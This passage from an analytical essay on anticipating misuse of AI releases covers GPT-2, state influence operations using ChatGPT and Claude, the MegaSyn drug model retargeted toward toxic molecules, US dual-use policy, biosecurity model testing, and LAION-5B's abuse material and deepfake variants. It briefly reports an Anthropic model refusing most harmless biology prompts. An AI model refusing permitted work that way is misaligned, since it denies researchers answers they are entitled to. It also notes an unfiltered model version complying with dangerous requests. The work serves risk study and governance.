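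Lipton's point about novelty is right, and Howard accepted it, but it doesn't settle whether the model was dangerous, because a fraudster cares about the text the model produces, not whether the method is new. Howard added that proving something possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology, so the announcement may have helped imitators.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious person to use as it stood. In the company's showcase story, for example, a unicorn has one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. But after a member of OpenAI's team told him he had linked to the wrong raw samples, Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected text was much closer to the showcase than he had thought.

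Zhang's broader argument was that public awareness protects people from technologies that deceive, such as photo editing, but not from those that destroy, such as nuclear weapons. He expected generated text to follow the same path as Photoshop, which caused alarm at first but which most people now take for granted. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replies that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. Public scepticism probably does make a single sensational forgery less effective, but it helps less against spam, where the sender needs to fool only one reader in many thousands. Zhang's position was closer to OpenAI's than his title suggests, since he accepted a short delay for especially risky models if the maker committed to a release date.

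By August, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers still saw a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. OpenAI's motives could have been mixed, but its staff had been writing about malicious use before they had this model to promote, which is some evidence that their concern was sincere.

### What silence proves

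*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer account of the experiment, sorts potential misusers into three tiers and describes how the company monitored threats. By November, OpenAI had seen some people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse.

Critics could reasonably say that the predicted harm had not arrived, but monitoring of this kind would have missed most of it. Anyone can run a downloaded model on a private computer without its maker knowing. People delete spam without asking whether a model wrote it, and no detector could have told them reliably. OpenAI conceded that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

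A lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence that none is happening when monitors are more likely to detect it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is misusing GPT-2. If the monitors would detect such misuse 20 per cent of the time and they report nothing, the probability falls only to 44 per cent (0.5 × 0.8, divided by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5). If they would detect it 90 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 9 per cent. OpenAI's position in 2019 was probably closer to the first case.

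This reply also weakens OpenAI's own argument. OpenAI listed the absence of evidence of misuse among the findings it published with the full model. If that absence is weak evidence against the danger, it is equally weak support for the release. A warning that no observation could count against would also be of little use to the next developer. It is better to ask what misuse would look like and who could see it.

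### What has happened since

Companies that run models on their own servers can see much more, because they process the requests. OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since early 2024, and its 2026 reports describe uses very similar to those it listed in 2019.

In June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group generated social media comments and images that blamed AI data centres for families' rising electricity bills, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. In August the company exposed Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the campaign seems to have reached relatively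 small audiences, although it was elaborate.

Two more operations followed in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes an Iranian group that used invented journalists to plant articles and also posted comments in bulk, and Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America and had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published appears to have been original research by local employees. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seemed to have no idea they worked for Russians. The employees intended no harm, unlike the people directing them.

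Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of harm. It describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, under seven headings: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud, and illicit distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. The cases include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic tries to measure *uplift*, the additional harm that an attacker could do because of AI, in terms of speed, scale and depth. It thinks the greater risk is that attackers work faster and more widely at every step of an attack, with fewer resources, and that commentators concentrate too much on AI that invents new ways to break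 into computers. Brundage and colleagues had predicted almost the same gains in efficiency and scalability.

### Wrong, early, or right about the use

| Forecast | Later evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: people would misuse GPT-2 in particular | No confirmed case by November 2019 | Unsupported |
| 2019: faked posts and misleading news | ChatGPT accounts generated comments and supported invented journalists in 2026 | Right about the use, wrong about the model |
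| 2019: a foreign power would train its own model for disinformation | State-linked operators used accounts on a commercial service | Right about the actor, wrong about the model |
| 2018: attacks using AI within twelve months (Black Hat survey) | No documented case at the time, many by 2026 | Probably early |
| 2018: attackers would copy a private model's parameters by questioning it | Illicit distillation, which copies a model's behaviour instead | Right about the aim, wrong about the method |
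| 2018: states would automate surveillance to suppress dissent | Systems built to find and monitor dissidents | Right |
| 2018: a cleaning robot would assassinate a minister | No known case | Wrong so far |

Howard, in the third row, was sure that people would use GPT-2 or something like it maliciously, and thought the most likely culprit was a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on its own copy. He did not foresee that operators would soon be able to use a far better model through an ordinary account. OpenAI's predictions of four misuses held up well because people already did these things by hand and would want to do them faster. The company was much less successful at identifying which model would make them practical.

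The forecast may seem wrong about GPT-2 partly because misuse of that model was harder to detect. Many published cases involve ChatGPT and Claude because the companies that run them can read users' requests. Nobody could read what people typed into GPT-2, and some spammers may well have used it in 2020 without leaving a trace.

Forecasts of scale have been less accurate. Howard feared a tool for influencing public debate on a massive scale, but the Burke Institute had a small audience, and the research centre in Latin America still depended on human staff. Getting people to read and believe propaganda was perhaps always harder than producing it. This evidence is biased, though, since the operations that companies catch and describe may be the clumsier ones.

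The 2018 list has no scenario for biological misuse, which now has its own heading in Anthropic's report. It also has nothing resembling a Russian research centre with sincere employees.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

People who argued about GPT-2 were often answering different questions. Zhang asked whether the model could write usable propaganda at all, Kreps and McCain asked how convincing its articles were, and OpenAI's monitors asked whether anyone was using it for harm. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates these questions into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Developers can only test for a malicious use that someone has thought of, so they first have to identify possible uses by asking experts, studying past incidents or reading lists of risks.

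At the plausibility stage, testers ask whether X can do Y even once. They usually do this by red-teaming, and can use other AI models to generate attempts in bulk. A failure proves less than a success because the testers may not have found the right approach, which Goldstein and Sastry call the capability elicitation problem. In one experiment they cite, adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's results. Zhang read GPT-2's samples and concluded that they were no use to a malicious agent, but the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned the model and got propaganda for four ideologies. To allow for missed capabilities, testers can add a safety margin and treat Y as plausible if further training might enable the model to do it.

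It is hard to tell from plausibility alone whether a criminal would bother. Performance tests measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply a model does a task, and above all whether it beats the tools that people already have. The model's maker can use a fixed test or run an experiment. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI's letters only slightly less often. The Cornell surveys also belong at this stage. They usefully compared GPT-2's text with real journalism, but the relevant alternative for a propagandist is a hired writer, or an old article with a new headline.

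A rough estimate of the time involved fills part of that gap. Suppose a hired writer needs 20 minutes to write a fake article, and an editor picking out GPT-2's usable attempts needs 2 minutes to read each one. OpenAI found that about half of the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The editor would then read two attempts on average for each usable article, which takes 4 minutes. On an obscure topic where only one attempt in 20 is usable, the editor would need 40 minutes, twice as long as the writer. With these invented times, GPT-2 would have saved time only on topics where more than one attempt in ten was usable.

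Performance tests cannot fully reproduce a real attack. The most informative experiment on propaganda would be to give a new model to a real propaganda agency and observe what it does, but that would be unethical. Tests on the published version may also miss what attackers do with a copy after removing its safeguards.

Investigators find evidence of observed use in companies' monitoring, journalism, public traces online and incident databases. Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording the application, the actor and the frequency. For GPT-2 in November 2019, the record would show talk of spam and phishing, no identified actors and no confirmed cases. The 2026 reports describe applications and actors much better, but still contain almost nothing on frequency. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to calculate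 how often people misuse Claude.

This is also the stage at which people most often discover that a forecast was wrong about the actor. In the 1980s, American officials feared that if the source code for encryption became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. The threat came instead from criminals who encrypted their own files to hide them from the police. Looking at real cases corrects mistakes like this, but what people do with one model may not predict what they do with the next. Even if people misused GPT-2 very little, that gave no assurance about its successors.

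The framework does not cover the severity of misuse, which CSET's summary leaves to other research. A maker might find that spam is very likely and a biological weapon very unlikely, and still have more reason to worry about the weapon. Better forecasting methods are also unlikely to make predictions very precise. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, and in most of those papers fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded.

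### How reach makes misuse likely

The sum for the voice model's 50,000 downloaders works for any release. Suppose that each user independently misuses an artefact with probability *p*. The chance that one user does not is 1 − *p*, the chance that none of *N* users does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and so the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Take an invented value of 1 in 100,000 for *p*.

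| Users | Expected number of misusers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

The model and its users' morals are the same in every row. Sharing a model with a hundred researchers is a different decision from putting it on a public website because of *N*, the number of people with access. OpenAI was in effect relying on this difference when it gave the larger versions of GPT-2 to partners before releasing them to everybody.

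The result is a prediction that someone in a large group of people will misuse the technology, but not who, how or when. In 2019 OpenAI could have been nearly certain that someone would eventually use a language model to fake public opinion, but it could not have predicted that accounts from China would pretend to be Americans worried about data centres and electricity bills. A maker can prepare for the general kind of misuse, for instance by funding work on detection, but it can't know which particular person to refuse access.

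The formula also assumes that one user's conduct does not affect another's, which is often false because people copy each other. A working scam attracts imitators, and one person may package a model into a tool that hundreds of others can use. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody publishes such a tool, that each user then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model, and that nobody misuses it otherwise. The average probability of misuse per user is still 1 in 100,000. With 100,000 users, though, the chance of any misuse falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, and if misuse does occur, there will be about ten cases. A maker who looked only at the chance of a first incident would think this safer, although the expected number of misusers is the same.

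Users are not a random sample either. A quiet trial with a hundred chosen partners gives a poor estimate of *p* for a general release, just as the voice model's trial with patients gave a poor estimate for fraud. Headlines about a dangerous AI may attract the people its maker hoped to avoid. The count of users can also be misleading, since one propaganda office may run fifty accounts under the same instructions.

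The maker may not control *N*. If one partner passes on the files, the number of users can grow from a hundred without limit. A group that trains its own copy, as the two students did, adds users whom the original maker never counted. The chance of GPT-2 being misused would not have been zero even if OpenAI had kept every version to itself.

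## MegaSyn: a drug-design model turned to toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. It worked on models of toxicity for years without considering malicious uses, whereas OpenAI listed such uses for GPT-2 before releasing the full model publicly. In 2020 the company was invited to speak at a Swiss security conference about how others might misuse this kind of software, and its scientists tested how their own model, MegaSyn, could be misused.

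### Six hours on the company's own computer

MegaSyn designs new molecules, guided by other models that predict how each design would behave in the body. Normally it rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For the talk, the company made it reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than publicly known agents.

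In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, says the work felt "a little surreal" because it was no different from what he usually did. He and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow down the results or test any of the substances, and they made none of them.

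Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides that reproduces part of the article, Ekins recalls how it was published. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that runs the conference, approved the text first. The authors had already left out details, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. After five months, the journal published the article by accident, before telling the authors.

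### What the invitation supplied

The four wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us" and called themselves naive. The company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. Its scientists vaguely knew that people worried about the security of pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these concerns didn't apply to them because they worked mostly on computers.

The scientists had the technical knowledge they needed, since avoiding poisonous molecules was part of their job, but they had never had a reason to want one. In the risk sum for malicious reuse, the starred use is the one that best serves a hostile actor's aim, so nobody can identify it without first imagining such an aim. The invitation led the scientists to imagine one, and they soon had their idea. It was unusually easy to act on because MegaSyn's purpose is written explicitly into its scoring rule. Someone who wants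 poison from MegaSyn has to change what the software rewards, whereas a fraudster can use the voice model as it is.

Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the experiment "trivial genius" and says that just about anyone who has done computational drug design knows that a program for reducing toxicity can also increase it. He was writing a month after the article appeared, when hindsight could have made the idea seem more obvious than it had been, but his technical point is sound. It also fits what the company's scientists said about themselves. They had not foreseen the misuse, although it was foreseeable. If someone had asked them whether the software could look for poisons, they would probably have said yes at once. Others in the field had probably overlooked the danger too, since the scientists knew of no recent publications on similar models that discussed it.

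In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans objects to leaving this to luck. He argues that American oversight concentrates on research that already worries officials, so new threats are most likely to appear where nobody is looking. He blames the assumption that good intentions lead to good outcomes, and wants researchers to pay attention to security throughout a project. His examples include funding panels with security specialists and iGEM, a competition that trains 6,000 synthetic biology students a year to consider the social context of their designs.

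Because Evans's claim that all research is dual use applies to every project, it would be useless for deciding which ones need a review. It makes more sense as a reason for every team to spend an afternoon asking what a hostile person would want from its work. The MegaSyn team got its first answer to that question quickly and with few resources.

### How much the experiment proved

This case involved no malicious reuse, because MegaSyn's developers ran the test themselves to see whether the software would design toxic molecules, and they did not plan to injure anyone. If it had produced nothing dangerous, they could have presented a more reassuring result. The experiment belongs to the plausibility stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework, where a single success is enough, so one recognisable chemical warfare agent would have shown that this misuse was plausible.

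The figure of 40,000 depends partly on the threshold, since a laxer one would have included more molecules. It also counts predictions, and nobody measured the toxicity of the new molecules. A search for extreme predictions tends to find the model's mistakes as well as real extremes. Suppose 40,000 molecules are all equally toxic and each prediction contains a random error. The hundred with the highest predictions will look exceptional, though they are no more toxic than the rest. Some of MegaSyn's results were truly toxic, since they included known warfare agents that were absent from its training data. But that is weak evidence of how many of the unfamiliar molecules would be as poisonous as predicted.

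Even with an accurate prediction of toxicity, making a weapon would be difficult. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Von Csefalvay adds that no model can reliably judge whether a molecule is practical to make, and that weapons designers need much more than toxicity. He expects virtually all of the 40,000 molecules to be useless in practice. The four authors had not checked whether anyone could make the molecules. They accepted that doing harm would still take some expertise, but claimed that machine learning reduces the amount needed.

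Von Csefalvay's other argument is that there is no need for new nerve agents when the existing ones are lethal enough. This would hold even if every prediction MegaSyn made were correct. If someone already has access to an effective poison, such a model may add almost no harm. This is a good reason to doubt that MegaSyn made an attack much more likely in 2022, but it is weaker as a forecast because it assumes that attackers' needs and the software will stay much the same. Von Csefalvay also points out that well-funded groups have long been able to search for new agents by computer and have produced little, although a state that succeeded would be unlikely to announce it.

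Sceptics could reasonably ask for better proof of the threat, but the direct way to get it would be to make the poison. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought the team was right to stop. Once they could show a potential threat, he said, "their obligation was not to push it any further." Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology could readily help people develop weapons. If both are right, responsible researchers may never produce the evidence that would justify a rule. Williams-Jones suggests a solution by connecting dual use with the precautionary principle, under which serious potential harm can justify action before the evidence is complete, and greater risks justify stronger measures.

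The four proposed fairly mild measures: keeping models like MegaSyn behind an interface that controls what users can do, setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and giving science students more training in ethics. They cited OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3 as a precedent. Von Csefalvay replies that this would hinder honest chemists and not stop a determined government. That is probably true of governments, which can build their own software, but a less skilled person who needs a finished tool is easier to stop.

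### Whether to run it and whether to publish

Publication brought the company unexpected attention. Ekins lists a White House meeting the same month, a talk to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and a telephone call from the FBI. He concludes that publishing led to more engagement with dual use, but asks, "should it have even happened?" He now recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting, and asking whether the work should be done at all. He also worries that people could use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

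The researchers had already expressed some of this unease in the article, writing that they had crossed a "grey moral boundary" and that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". If von Csefalvay is right that the field already knew the technique, skilled chemists learned nothing from the article. It may still have given people outside the field the idea, much as OpenAI's announcement may have helped imitators of GPT-2.

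Publishing the warning without the details seems easier to defend than generating 40,000 designs. The warning reached officials who could act on it. The company had no use for the full list and had to keep it from everyone else. A much smaller run would have supported the same talk, though it might have interested fewer journalists. Von Csefalvay thinks the headlines were bad for the field and that public alarm could lead to rules that impede research without making anyone safer.

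### The official test in the life sciences

American biologists already had an official standard for anticipating misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced policies dating back to 2012. It applied to research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An outcome counted as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to be confident of it, but outcomes they would consider technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

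For research to meet this test, experts must expect it to yield something open to serious misuse, but they need not expect anyone to misuse it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, defines foreseeable misuse by what people may reasonably be expected to do. The American test suits biologists, who know much more about their experiments than about terrorists. It also depends on what experts in general would expect, so a researcher could not escape it by saying the possibility had never occurred to them.

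MegaSyn closely fits the wording about minor modification, but the policy would not have required anyone to review it. Its binding rules covered work with biological agents and toxins. The government only encouraged institutions to review computer models that could directly enable the design of new agents or toxins.

In July 2026 the government replaced this policy with the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

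| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Dual use research of concern, and pathogens that could cause pandemics | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and some research abroad |
| Main remedy | Oversight by institutions and funders | A ban on federal funding, with independent review of borderline projects |
| What experts would expect | Defines "reasonably anticipated" | Defines "has the potential" in almost the same words |
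| Purely computational research | Voluntary review | Not prohibited unless it involves an "entity of concern" |

The new ban covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous results, if it could also seriously harm society. Seeking such results is therefore enough to meet the first part of the test, but research can also meet it without that aim. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody anticipated, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. This is fairer than penalising them for failing to predict those results.

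SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. The definition of borderline research covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the listed outcomes, which seems broader than work that experts would expect to have a non-trivial chance of doing so. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the ban is planned to start in mid-November 2026, and that the American Society for Microbiology objects that it will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, announced in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it had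 set its own requirements.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology, with no ban on funding. The policy applies once a project plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer work. An American company could therefore repeat the MegaSyn experiment today without breaching the policy, because the work stays on a computer and the policy covers biological agents and toxins of biological origin, not synthetic chemicals.

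Under the exception for entities of concern, the same computer study can be acceptable or prohibited depending on who takes part. Officials are to list the countries, institutions and individuals they distrust, and the list serves as a rough substitute for knowing anyone's intentions. It will exclude some honest scientists in the listed countries and miss a malicious one in the United States.

### Anticipating misuse of biological models

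Biological AI models work with data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers test what a model enables people to do before it is released. They advise against basing the tests on lists of pathogens, which can miss new dangers, or on particular attack plots. They cite an earlier National Academies report that described trying to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology as futile.

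A published list of worrying capabilities still depends on imagining an attacker, as the MegaSyn case did, because its writers can only decide what to include by considering what an attacker would want. The list makes that reasoning available to developers who have never met a security specialist, so they do not have to wait for an invitation to think about misuse. It will not cover any aim that its writers did not consider.

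Pannu and colleagues would begin with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, because a transmissible disease, unlike a poison, can spread without limit. They are also concerned about the design of more toxic molecules, but MegaSyn would not rank first among their priorities. They want developers to decide in advance which test results would be unacceptable and how they would respond, such as by restricting access to approved users. A developer who sets the limit only after seeing the results will be tempted to put it just above them. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) gives policymakers a similar "if-then" framework that matches hazardous capabilities with responses.

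Practice was well behind these proposals in 2025. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, had signed a voluntary commitment to test for serious dangers before release. Yet Pannu and colleagues knew of no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Academics also usually publish such models in full, after which they can't be withdrawn. Checking a dangerous prediction in the laboratory could cause an accident, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure a related but harmless ability. Good proxy tests would give sceptics some of the evidence they wanted about MegaSyn without anyone making a poison.

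Outside testing is further along for general-purpose models, which also answer questions about biology, than for drug-design models. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. The testers found that one early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. OpenAI heard from misuse specialists while it could still change the model, whereas Collaborations Pharmaceuticals heard from such specialists years into its work.

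One can seldom tell from a question about biology why someone is asking it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 prompts in three tiers. SecureBio thinks that models should restrict the most dangerous topics, answer harmless questions for everyone, and reserve a middle tier, named after dual use research of concern, for verified researchers. Checking identity gives some evidence of good faith, though a verified researcher can still have bad intentions. Models can also be too cautious. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the figure rose to about 57 per cent. Because models can change like this after release, a test at launch can soon be out of date.

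GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use such different methods and baselines that regulators struggle to compare their results. It also finds that evaluations cover special access programmes for trusted users less consistently, though these can change how risky a model is. Regulators could instead check people when they order materials, which doesn't require anyone to have foreseen how they would use the software. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the government's screening policy covers only federally funded science.

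Most of this work focuses on people who intend harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that this work has neglected accidents, which AI could make more common by allowing more people to attempt ambitious experiments. The report focuses particularly on "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, whose intentions are benign or ambiguous. Screening for malice would let most of them through, and giving them training and safer equipment may be more useful than refusing their requests.

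## LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion: both kinds of harm from one release

In August 2022, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, for anyone to download. Its developers had trained it on part of LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web images that contained abusive material despite its makers' attempts to filter it out. After the release, people built versions of the model that produce pictures of real women without their consent. The harm from the abusive material was unintended, while much of the harm from the modified versions was malicious reuse, though both came from the same dataset and the model trained on it.

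### From web links to an image generator

In the early 2020s a few companies were training models on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and they kept their collections private. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the non-profit LAION built a public alternative. LAION took image links from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and paired each link with the image's *alt text*, a short description for readers who can't see the picture. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, to discard poor matches. The collection shrank from about 50 billion images to 5.85 billion pairs. LAION published the links and descriptions but no images, so anyone who wants to train a model has to download the pictures from their original sites.

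Stable Diffusion's developers trained it mainly on the English-language pairs and on some selections of sharper or more attractive pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to predict that noise, using the description as a guide. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a new description. It therefore learns what "a doctor" or "a woman" looks like from whatever pictures appeared with those words on the web.

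Each maker in the chain said what its artefact was for, and the next group went further.

| Artefact | Stated purpose | What others did with it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Research, with any deployed use out of scope | LAION selected billions of pairs with it |
| LAION-5B | Academic research only, in its current form | Developers trained Stable Diffusion on it and allowed commercial use |
| Stable Diffusion | Research only (model card), or any lawful use outside a list of bans (licence) | Users made variants that depict real people |

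Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) argued in *Multimodal datasets* that OpenAI had not intended CLIP for a job like LAION's. If misuse means any use outside the intended one, LAION had arguably misused CLIP before anyone misused LAION's data, though without wanting to hurt anybody. LAION also undercut its own advice. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended academic use only, but their paper dates from two months after Stable Diffusion's release, and in it they presented the model as evidence of the dataset's value and thanked Stability AI for its financial support.

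### What the audits found

Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with 414 million image-text pairs, within weeks of its release in 2021. When they typed ordinary words for women or ethnic groups into LAION's search page, it often returned pornography. Other searches returned racial and political stereotypes. Because the search software might have distorted the results, they also counted captions. "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, appeared in 34,516 captions, and 11,782 of those entries (34 per cent) had a word suggesting sexual content in the caption or web address. LAION's automatic flag marked only 164 of the 11,782 as unsafe. The word list was crude, since it included "hot" and "adult", and it would have matched "photo" if the search accepted parts of words. The count therefore probably exaggerates how much the flag missed, but the search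 results suggest that it missed a lot.

CLIP added biases of its own. Birhane and colleagues used it to score two descriptions of a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The accurate one, which mentioned an astronaut and the American flag, scored 0.28, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION-400M included only pairs that scored at least 0.3, so it would have excluded the accurate description and included the sexist one. The example shows how a dataset can become sexist without anyone at LAION wanting that, though the team picked it to make a point and it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

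The team knew that LAION was planning a much larger dataset. They warned that collections like this one contain illegal images and that a model might memorise some of them. They suggested a research-only licence. LAION responded by improving its labels for inappropriate content. It tried to filter out illegal material but labelled offensive pictures instead of removing them, so that researchers could study how to clean such data. Its software marked about 3 per cent of LAION-5B as unsafe.

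In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre that studied online harm, began looking for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. He compared digital fingerprints of the images most likely to be abuse material with databases of known material, without viewing the images himself, and a Canadian child protection centre checked matches. His paper, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), reported many hundreds of known instances. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset.

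LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023 (LAION, 2023). In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links after checking the original against about 16 million fingerprints from child protection organisations. LAION (2024) calls that number an upper limit on the links to suspected material, because many were probably dead. But fingerprints match only images that somebody has already reported, so the limit applies only to known material. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. About 30 per cent of the links he checked no longer worked, though some may have worked when Stable Diffusion's developers downloaded the images.

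Repairing the dataset could also have helped criminals, because a public list of the deleted links would have served as a directory of illegal material. LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, which hides the illegal links among them.

By Duff's failure test, nobody intended these harms, because LAION's plan would have worked just as well without the abusive images. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that the dataset's builders seemed to be "AI enthusiasts" without much experience of safety measures. But they had foreseen the danger in general terms, since they built filters against it, and 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders discussed the possibility on their public chat server in 2021. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023.

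The harm was also largely preventable. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that a child safety organisation could have helped LAION exclude all known abuse material while it was compiling the dataset. LAION now recommends such partnerships to others. It complains that it learned of the Stanford findings from the press only a day before publication, whereas researchers who discover a security flaw normally warn the people responsible first. The complaint is fair because some of the links still worked, but the person who tipped off Thiel had already tried and failed to get something done.

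### Variants made to depict real people

A user can fine-tune an open image model to reproduce one person's likeness and then share the resulting variant. An audit of LAION-5B could not have counted these variants, because users made them after downloading the finished model. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied such variants on two large model-sharing sites. They used names, labels, descriptions and download figures, and for ethical reasons generated no images. On one site they collected every variant its uploader had labelled "Celebrity". They then searched both sites for two popular families of image models and classified 15,349 variants by hand.

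| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| "Celebrity" variants on one site, November 2022 to December 2024 | 34,439 |
| Downloads of those variants | 14.9 million |
| New "Celebrity" variants in December 2024 alone | Almost 2,400 |
| Variants classified by hand as depicting a real person | About 2,080 of 15,349 |
| Share of those variants that depict women | 96% |

About three fifths of the variants that the team classified as depicting real people were built on a newer open model from another company rather than on Stable Diffusion. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, the month that model came out. Actresses and musicians were the most common targets among the hundred most downloaded variants, but at least one variant depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

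Not all of these variants are malicious reuse, since someone could use one to make a harmless portrait or a political joke. Uploaders labelled 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and gave fewer than 1 per cent the more explicit labels that the team counted. These shares probably understate how many were meant for sexual pictures, because the site banned suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The site didn't clearly ban variants that could produce such pictures, as long as the pictures advertising them were innocent.

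A man who uses the model to make sexual pictures of a colleague for himself plans to use her likeness sexually without her consent. That harms her whether or not she learns of it, so by this standard he reuses the model maliciously, although he bears her no ill will. He might plead that he never wanted to hurt her and hoped she would not find out, much as a fraudster might plead that he only wanted a gain.

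The downloads are also hard to convert into an amount of harm. A person may download a variant several times, download it and never use it, or make thousands of pictures from a single copy. The figures exclude private exchanges. The 14.9 million is better understood as a measure of reach, like the number of users in the GPT-2 calculation.

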